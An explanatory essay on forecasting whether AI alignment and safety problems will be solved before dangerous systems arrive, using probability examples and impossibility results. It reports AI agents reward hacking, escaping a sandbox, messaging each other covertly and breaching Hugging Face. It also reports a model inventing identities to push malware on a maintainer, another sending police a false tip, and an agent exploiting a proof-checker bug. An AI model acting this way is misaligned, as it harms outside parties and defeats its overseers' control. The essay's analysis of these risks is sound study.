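# Estimating whether AI safety problems will be solved in time

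## The question and the background it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm in several known ways for which nobody yet has an adequate remedy. To forecast whether researchers will find the remedies before the systems that need them arrive, one must estimate how much work each problem still needs, how fast that work will go and when the systems will arrive. All three are uncertain, and the amount of work is especially hard to estimate because a problem's difficulty becomes clear only once somebody has solved it. Companies and governments still act on some answer, whether or not they have written it down, each time they approve a stronger model or hold one back.

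Jacob Coxon gave one such answer publicly on 8 September 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as careful. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Nairametrics, 2026) quotes him as suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

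Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes his reply. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

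Hubinger makes several claims in the post, and they call for different evidence. He says Anthropic has no plan yet, which is a claim about the present that he is well placed to make. Judging whether the work is on track requires comparing the pace of research with a date. His phrase "not clearly on track" leaves open a fair chance of success, which "clearly not on track" would not. His estimate of more than 10% expresses his confidence about an event that has never happened.

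### Alignment and how developers train models

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how the model should behave), and if it could plausibly influence the output. A model that gives a harmless answer for a bad reason is misaligned under this definition. Reading a model's outputs is therefore not enough to determine whether it is aligned, and the definition allows that the tools for looking inside may not exist yet.

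AI safety problems begin with how developers make language models. A model's behaviour emerges from training, which has two main stages, rather than from rules that developers write down.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. If that probability was 0.20, the penalty is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. At 0.25 it would be 1.39. The program slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that this kind of training yields "a predictor,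 not an agent", meaning something with no goals of its own, and that experience with building larger models has borne this out so far.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Extensive use of reinforcement learning to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning began only in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, as a speaker pointed out in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, and other developers quickly followed.

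The score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, so a model can score well without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a model must write a program that passes ten tests. It can write one that works, or one that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both get full marks, so training reinforces both. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, says that his own company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often reward hacked. Reward hacking can go well beyond faking test results. Mother Jones describes how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat an automatic grader. Hubinger adds that a model that learns to reward hack during training can also misbehave in settings unrelated to the original task.

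### Superintelligence and the limits of checking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines it, in the words of a petition against building it, as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS a more extreme example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. Hubinger worries about reaching superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

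Hubinger expects alignment to be harder there mainly because developers lose what he calls ground truth. As long as a person can read the record of what a model did and see whether something is wrong, developers can find a fault, change the training and look again. Once the work is too complex for any person to judge, a good score may mean that the work is good or that its flaws are too subtle to catch. The grader in reinforcement learning has the same trouble telling the two apart. Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising work that people cannot check unaided, for instance by having other models help the human reviewer.

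Hubinger thought in November 2025 that developers had not really faced this problem yet. The records were getting long, and help from a model saved time, but people could still understand everything in them. Leike describes the same period as alignment "on easy mode". His team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear right answers, made little progress, and does not really know why.

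### Evidence for and against Hubinger's statement

In one sense Anthropic does have a plan. Leike argues that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Since alignment research is their own field, people can read and understand the model's work. Hubinger calls automated alignment research "a very good plan" but thinks it is insufficient. He argues that automation comes gradually, so people may have to do much of the hard part themselves, and that the automated researcher must itself be aligned enough to trust. Researchers who have not worked on the hard problems will also not know what to ask it or how to judge its answers, and in a race there may be no time left at the end. So when he wrote in September that there was no plan, he presumably meant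 none that he expects to be enough. His disagreement with Leike is narrower than the headlines suggest, and is largely about whether the automated researcher will arrive before people face the hard problems.

The most encouraging evidence comes from tests of existing models. In the audits that Leike relies on, one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another by putting it in a compromising scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could avert by harming people, and a separate model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and one well-known failure, in which a model acting as an agent turns against the people it works for, almost disappeared. Leike calls the method very imperfect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025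 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers, and after his September post he again described the threat from current models as low, according to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026). He already accepts the good audit results, so they would count against his view only if there were some reason to think that the methods keep working when people can no longer check.

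People with inside knowledge have given testimony on the other side. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has less reason to echo an Anthropic employee, and Singh quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. These statements support the claim that a solution is missing, but they are weaker evidence of how far away one is, since nobody at either company has seen a finished solution.

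Experiments on "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted form of misalignment, could provide better evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that they make success and failure measurable. If a training method reliably removed planted misalignment that human reviewers could not have spotted from behaviour, and if researchers could predict when the method would fail, Hubinger's pessimism would be much less justified. Repeated failure, especially on models trained to pursue goals over long periods, would strengthen the case for it.

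### The pace of AI capability in late 2026

Whether safety work is on track also depends on when the systems arrive, and by most measures capability was improving fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the result as tasks of about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The gains were startling on problems where a machine can check the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* credits Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in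 mathematics. Models improved less on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier that month METR had also reported on Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours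 on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Ramez Naam thinks company data of this kind undercut the benchmarks, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than METR's curve would suggest.

### Subjective and conditional probability

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number for how confident he is. Such a number should still respond to evidence. At the beginning of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because much larger models had remained predictors. His biggest worry in 2024, at 20–25%, was reinforcement learning on tasks that take a long time in the real world, such as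 running a company, where acquiring money and influence helps the score. That remained his biggest worry, because developers had done little training of this kind and so had learnt little about the danger. Events can rarely prove a single figure wrong, however. If a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance, humanity's survival doesn't show he was wrong, because he gave it a 90% chance.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. For events A and B,

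P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Much disagreement about AI risk becomes clearer when the risk is split into two probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that only a superintelligence could kill everyone. The chance of extinction within ten years is then the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. One person may think arrival is 80% likely and extinction after it 12.5% likely, while another puts arrival at 20% and extinction after it at 50%. Both get a 10% chance of extinction, but the first thinks alignment will probably go well and the second thinks it is as likely to fail as to succeed. When Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board, he was disputing the chance of an early arrival, which leaves open how hard alignment is.

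### Three estimates that people confuse

People who ask whether AI safety will be "solved in time" may have any of three probabilities in mind:

- that researchers solve a given problem in time, say scalable oversight;
- that they solve every problem on which safe superintelligence depends;
- that no catastrophe happens.

An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. Let there be three necessary problems, each with a 70% chance of a solution in time, and let success on one have no bearing on the others, which is unlikely to hold in practice. The chance of solving all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Now suppose that the world avoids catastrophe with 95% probability if researchers solve all three, and with 80% probability if they leave at least one unsolved. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

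0.343 × 0.95 + 0.657 × 0.80 ≈ 0.85.

So the same set of beliefs gives 70%, 34% or 85%, depending on the question.

The 80% is this high because a catastrophe may not occur even without a solution. Developers may never build the dangerous system, or governments may stop them. A system that nobody knew how to align may turn out harmless. Precautions may also work. Hubinger wants researchers to work on control, meaning measures that keep a misaligned model from sabotaging their work, as "a second layer of defense" in case they do not solve the alignment problems in time. The 95% is not 100% because an aligned system still does what somebody wants, which may be harmful. Leike remarks that making an evil version of Claude would be pretty easy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, fears that success would leave superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

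Hubinger's post contains two of these estimates. "Not clearly on track" is about solving one problem, alignment for superintelligence, and "above 10%" is about the most extreme catastrophe, extinction. Someone could think the problem will most likely go unsolved and still put the chance of extinction at 15%. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* conflated the two estimates when it presented his post as an admission that Anthropic has no plan it considers sufficient to prevent extinction. He had written only that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment.

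## What it means for a safety problem to be solved

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he did not say what would count as solving it. One reader may picture a proof that the system can never do harm, another a training method that has worked well so far. At least five different conditions go by the name of a solution:

- a solution is possible in principle;
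- somebody knows a method;
- the method works on the systems that need it;
- people have good reason to believe that it works;
- developers use it.

A problem can meet one of these conditions but not the next. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) considers a neural network that takes inputs of a fixed length and always finishes its calculation. In principle, one could find out whether it is aligned by running it on every possible input and having a judge program approve or reject each output. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. For L = 300, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, that makes about 2 × 10^90 runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A complete check is therefore possible in principle, but nobody knows how to carry it out.

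Melo and colleagues also describe a method that works on some systems and fails on others. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This is reliable for any model that always finishes running, provided that somebody can write the judge. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer puts the same model in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again, because the judge checks only single outputs and the loop may never end.

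Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, recount that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped through its package registry, a service for downloading software components, by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A sandbox without these vulnerabilities that had passed the same tests would have worked, but OpenAI would have had no better reason to trust it. Kang and Kim call a system in this position a "lucky guesser".

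The same incident shows why use is a separate condition. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation, though they might not have stopped the attack even if they had been on. Developers also use methods without good reason to believe the methods will keep working, as Samuel Marks's remark about "nudging" models suggests.

### Recognising a solution

Developers can act only on what they have reason to believe, so an ambiguous result can be almost as bad as having no solution. Suppose a developer gives a new alignment method a 50% chance of working on its next model. If the method works, it passes the tests 95% of the time. If it doesn't, it still passes 60% of the time, because many of the flaws appear only in work that people cannot check. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty. After a pass, the chance that the method works is

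0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

The developer can release the model and accept a 39% chance that the method has failed. Or it can halt, which probably means shelving a safe model, perhaps while a less careful rival goes ahead. Repeating the tests helps little if they all miss the same failures. If only 2% of failed methods could pass the tests, a single pass would raise the chance that the method works from 61% to 98%. Research on better tests can therefore be worth as much as research on better methods.

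Tests of safety are also harder to interpret than tests of skill. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must show that nobody can make the system do certain things. The failures are therefore more informative than the overall score. A system that passes 99.9% of 10,000 tests still fails ten, and ten attempts to switch off its monitoring would be much more serious than ten rude answers.

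### Safety by degrees and final failures

Many people think of AI safety the way they think of car safety, as work that nobody expects to be finished. Engineers add seat belts and better brakes, governments count the deaths, and the public accepts some number of them. On this view, developers have already partly solved alignment, since nobody would pay for models that ignored instructions altogether.

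Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the comparison does not hold for superintelligence. He writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. He expects people to get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

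If safety is a matter of degree, the probability that a safety problem will be solved depends on the threshold for calling it solved. A forecaster might think there is an 80% chance that by 2030 AI agents will cause serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a 40% chance that the rate will be below one in a million, and a 10% chance that it will be below one in a billion. Any of these could be the probability that the problem will be solved, depending on what rate of harm the person asking will tolerate.

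If one failure would be final, the line is easier to draw, because the failure either happens or doesn't. But the chance of avoiding one still depends on the period. A system with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year has about a 90% chance of getting through a century without one (0.999^100), but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. Yampolskiy's remark about partial safety is therefore true of the harm but not of the risk, and cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be a great achievement. He is right, though, that people could not learn from extinction as car makers learnt from crashes, so they would need good reason to trust the solution beforehand.

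Joe Carlsmith instead defines success by the outcome. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it forever and solving it completely. His earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* requires that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of its benefits. Under this definition, a lasting ban would avoid the problem without solving it. The definition makes the goal clear, but people can apply it only after the dangerous system exists, so it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to build one.

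### Großmann's three claims

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and for all. He finds this idea even among the harshest critics of AI, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop until alignment is solved. He argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where people do define it, and that where it looks solvable, solving it would not be enough to prevent harm.

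Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, and asks what a system should be aligned with. If people decide afterwards, they can call almost any harm unintended. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, yet a later disaster involving transformers would make the AI misaligned in retrospect. Developers must therefore fix the target in advance. Human values make a poor target because they differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI. Some philosophers propose using principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people would then have to agree on what is fair.

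This is a good argument against using "human values" as a specification, but it is less convincing against narrower targets. Großmann himself quotes an agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack. It noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then proposed to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. The target was clear enough in that case, but the agents disregarded it.

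Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient is about how aligned systems interact with each other and with society. For example, a small group of hackers might give up when it meets unfamiliar software, but a model could help the group continue by explaining the architecture and interpreting the logs, which are both permissible requests. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but performed worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. His claim is still plausible. It lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe after researchers have solved alignment, which was 95% in the previous section's invented example, but it doesn't affect the chance that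 they will solve it.

Großmann gives several reasons for thinking that alignment can't be solved. Training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, models can evade monitors, and the knowledge needed for useful work is often the knowledge needed for harm. For example, a model told never to attack software might notice an unknown flaw in a cryptographic library and work around it, and the odd workaround could show an attacker where the flaw is. Rare failures also add up, since a model that fails once in a million tasks and performs 100 million a day will fail about 100 times a day. These are serious practical difficulties, but whether they prevent a solution depends on which failures people are willing to accept. His remaining reason comes from mathematics and sounds more final.

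### What the impossibility results rule out

Melo and colleagues explain how to defeat any verifier, a program meant to read any AI system's code and correctly report whether the system is aligned. Someone could build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves perfectly if it is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to argue that nobody can strictly contain a superintelligence.

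*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example: a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who could certify that the program will never open the safe would have proved the conjecture.

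Kang and Kim put the difficulty in symbols. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, breaks the safety rule within s steps. Then P is safe if

for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Although a single violation proves that P is unsafe, no number of successful tests can prove that it is safe, because the next input might cause a violation.

Undecidability means that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but Kang and Kim stress that it does not prevent a proof about a particular program. Such proofs usually rely on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes a violation. Take a program that starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and must never reach 7. The invariant is that the number is even. It holds at 0, and adding 2 preserves it, so the program never reaches 7, however many steps it runs. Melo and colleagues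 therefore recommend that developers build AI systems from components already proved to be aligned, since they cannot expect to verify an arbitrary finished model.

A proof of this kind depends on four conditions that it cannot establish. The proof checker must be reliable, the underlying mathematics must be consistent, the formal rule must express what people mean by safety, and the system in the proof must match the system in the world. Kang and Kim report that even the checker can fail. In 2026 an OpenAI agent exploited a bug in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to "prove" a falsehood.

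More ambitious impossibility claims have the same limit. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that for any alignment method that preserves a model's capabilities, one can construct a model with a hidden backdoor that survives the method. This does not show that the models developers actually train have such backdoors. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can in principle check a single fixed system on finite hardware, though the check may take impossibly long. He argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will remain safe after it rewrites itself. Developers might respond by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up generality. He may be right, but it would still matter how much capability developers would lose under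 the restriction.

These theorems concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle says his theorems give no probability of harm, and he found that the obstruction was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. This is only mildly reassuring, because the obstruction is certain to arise with programs written to defeat the checker. A misaligned model that understood how people check its code might write such programs.

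Großmann acknowledges that his worst-case results leave open whether restricted systems can be proved safe, so his argument supports a narrower conclusion than his title, namely that nobody will find a general procedure that certifies every AI system. A proof of safety would require systems designed to allow one, and today's language models, whose behaviour emerges from training, are not. If developers keep building models like these, a proof of safety is unlikely, and the remaining question is what weaker evidence would be good enough.

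### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who believe people can control advanced AI. He writes that nobody has shown this is possible even in principle, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in it. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, but concludes that they can only hope to make a self-improving superintelligence safer, not completely safe.

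Yampolskiy also quotes a good reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky points out that "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". The claim that safe superintelligence is theoretically impossible covers every possible design, so one working design would refute it. Yampolskiy wants impossibility in the mathematical sense, but undecidability establishes it only for general verification. The lack of a proof that control is possible is weak evidence that it isn't. Delivery companies find good routes every day, although finding the best one is intractable in the worst case.

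Yampolskiy's point about having one chance is more troubling, because it would hold even if a solution were possible and somebody knew it. Großmann, who also doubts that guarantees will come, recommends that society keep monitoring AI, restrict harmful uses and become better at recovering from failures, which is sensible advice when people survive the failures.

### What a usable definition must state

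Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems. One requires only that systems behave broadly as their operators intend, while another requires a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. A forecaster could reasonably think the first is likely to be achieved and the second is almost hopeless.

A usable definition of "solved", like a usable forecasting question, must state which system it covers, the conditions of use, the tolerated failure rate and who judges the result. "Researchers will solve containment by 2028" states none of these. A better version might be "By the end of 2028, when a thousand of OpenAI's most capable agents at the time try to leave a sandbox together, they will succeed in fewer than one run in a million, as judged by an outside evaluator with access to all the records." Changing any part could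 change the probability a great deal. A single agent has fewer ways to find a hole than a thousand working together, one escape in a thousand runs is a much easier standard, and OpenAI might be more lenient with itself than an outsider.

For a superintelligence, the hardest part may be finding someone who can judge whether a safety problem has been solved. An evaluator can check a sandbox's records to see whether anything got out, but perhaps nobody could check a superintelligence's design for its successor. The design would still be either safe or unsafe, but people would have to decide whether to build it without knowing which.

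## What "in time" means

To say whether researchers will solve a problem in time, a forecaster also needs a deadline, the moment by which a solution must be in use to prevent the harm. The deadline could fall before developers train the dangerous system, use it internally, or release it to the public, or before the harm becomes irreversible.

The right deadline depends on when the harm can begin. If the worry is that a model will teach terrorists to make a weapon, little can go wrong until outsiders can use the model, so its public release or theft is a sensible deadline. A model that can break out of its developer's computers is dangerous as soon as it can act on them. This can happen during training, because the model may already run code and use tools in reinforcement learning.

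The latest possible deadline is the point after which people can no longer regain control of AI, and it is the hardest to see coming. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People may still regain control after such a loss. In his Hinton Lectures in late 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, described a permanent loss, an AI takeover after which anyone who tried to stop the systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A solution would then be useless, but people may be unable to tell how close that point is, so developers can hardly plan around it.

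### The 2026 incidents in testing and training

The attack on Hugging Face shows that public release can be too late a deadline for solving safety problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents that were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. Their staff repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

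Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had already taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and they later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days after that disclosure.

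A rule that OpenAI must solve its safety problems before public release would not have helped, because this model was never going to be publicly released. Some remedies already existed, including production safeguards that OpenAI had not used in these tests. The company later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates itself, with the benefit of hindsight.

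The deadline for this problem fell during training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. Outsiders know less about the weeks before the breach. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

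Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists further cases:

- The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model invented identities to pressure a real person, who maintained software on GitHub, into accepting malware.
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.
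- Agents tried and apparently failed to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce, a research lab, thought the attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them.

These cases are weaker evidence about the deadline. For instance, Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so its false tip shows only that a careless test can reach real people.

OpenAI has since moved its deadline earlier. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, whether or not it plans to release them.

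### A race between two uncertain dates

Suppose a forecaster has chosen a deadline. Let S be the time until researchers find a solution and D the time until that deadline. Both are uncertain, and the forecaster wants to estimate the probability that S is smaller than D.

Suppose that S has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years, which means that a solution is equally likely to turn up in any short period, given that nobody has found one yet. Its rate is 1/10 = 0.1 per year. Let D also be exponential, with a mean of 5 years and so a rate of 0.2, and let the two be independent. The probability density of a solution at time t is 0.1e^(−0.1t), and the chance that the deadline has not yet passed is e^(−0.2t). Multiplying them and adding up over all times gives

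P(S < D) = ∫₀^∞ 0.1e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.2t) dt = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3.

The median solution date is 6.9 years away, and the median deadline is only 3.5 years away. Researchers still have a one in three chance of solving the problem in time, because the solution may come early or the deadline may come late.

A solution helps only if developers adopt it before the deadline. If adoption takes a year, the deadline must not arrive during that extra year, which has probability e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The chance of success falls to 0.82 × 1/3, or about 27%. Choosing an earlier deadline also lowers the chance. Suppose D is the date of public release but the danger starts with internal use six months before. With a year for adoption, researchers need the solution a year and a half before release, and their chance is e^(−0.3) × 1/3, or about 25%.

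If capability research goes twice as fast, the mean time to the deadline falls to 2.5 years. Leaving out the adoption lag, the chance of success drops from 33% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. If safety research also doubles its speed, the chance returns to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 33%, since only the ratio of the two speeds matters. But this holds only if adoption speeds up too. If developers still need a full year to adopt the solution, doubling both research speeds lowers the chance from 27% to 22%.

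The exponential distribution is convenient but rather unrealistic, because it implies that after five years of work the solution is still ten years away on average, however much researchers have learnt. The example is more useful for seeing which changes matter than for making a numerical estimate about any real problem.

### Why the two dates are not independent

As AI improves, coding agents speed up both safety experiments and the building of stronger models. *Alignment is not solved* reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which managers of alignment teams at Anthropic were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter must think that the tools make the remaining people at least a third more productive. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different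 things at different times, but if safety research sped up by a third while capability research doubled in speed, the chance in the example would fall from 33% to 0.133/(0.133 + 0.4), or 25%, because safety research would have sped up less than capability research.

The dates are also linked because researchers cannot study some problems until a suitable system exists. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised messages grew out of training other agents to work in teams. Researchers could hardly have observed this in models from before such training. To solve a problem like that, they have only the interval between the first system that shows it and the first system in which it is dangerous. If a solution takes ten years on average from when work can start, and the interval is two years, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, whether the dangerous system arrives in 2030 or 2060. A delay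 helps only if it lengthens that interval. If the problem first appears in the dangerous system, researchers can have solved it in time only if they foresaw it.

More hopefully, a visible failure can also postpone the deadline. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training and temporarily held back its largest planned run.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI are often used as a stand-in for the deadline, but forecasters mean different things by "AGI". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a median of mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. They reserve "AGI" for a more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

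Christiano gave no date for AGI, but he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. A takeover would require systems able to overpower human institutions, so he must think such systems could arrive very soon. He stresses that no quantitative model or reference class (a set of similar past cases) supports a particular number. Darrell West, by contrast, forecasts that AI will take years, if not decades, to match all human skills.

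Part of this spread comes from the definitions. AI could take over software engineering well before it matches people at everything else, so West could accept Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder without changing his own. The relevant milestone also depends on the safety problem. Knowing whether to trust AI to write its successor's code becomes urgent around when the automated coder arrives, while supervising work that no human expert can follow may become urgent only later.

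The rest is real disagreement, and even one person's forecast can change quickly. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. They changed their forecasts partly because the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5 as they had thought. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks three years long, but he lowered that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have settled.

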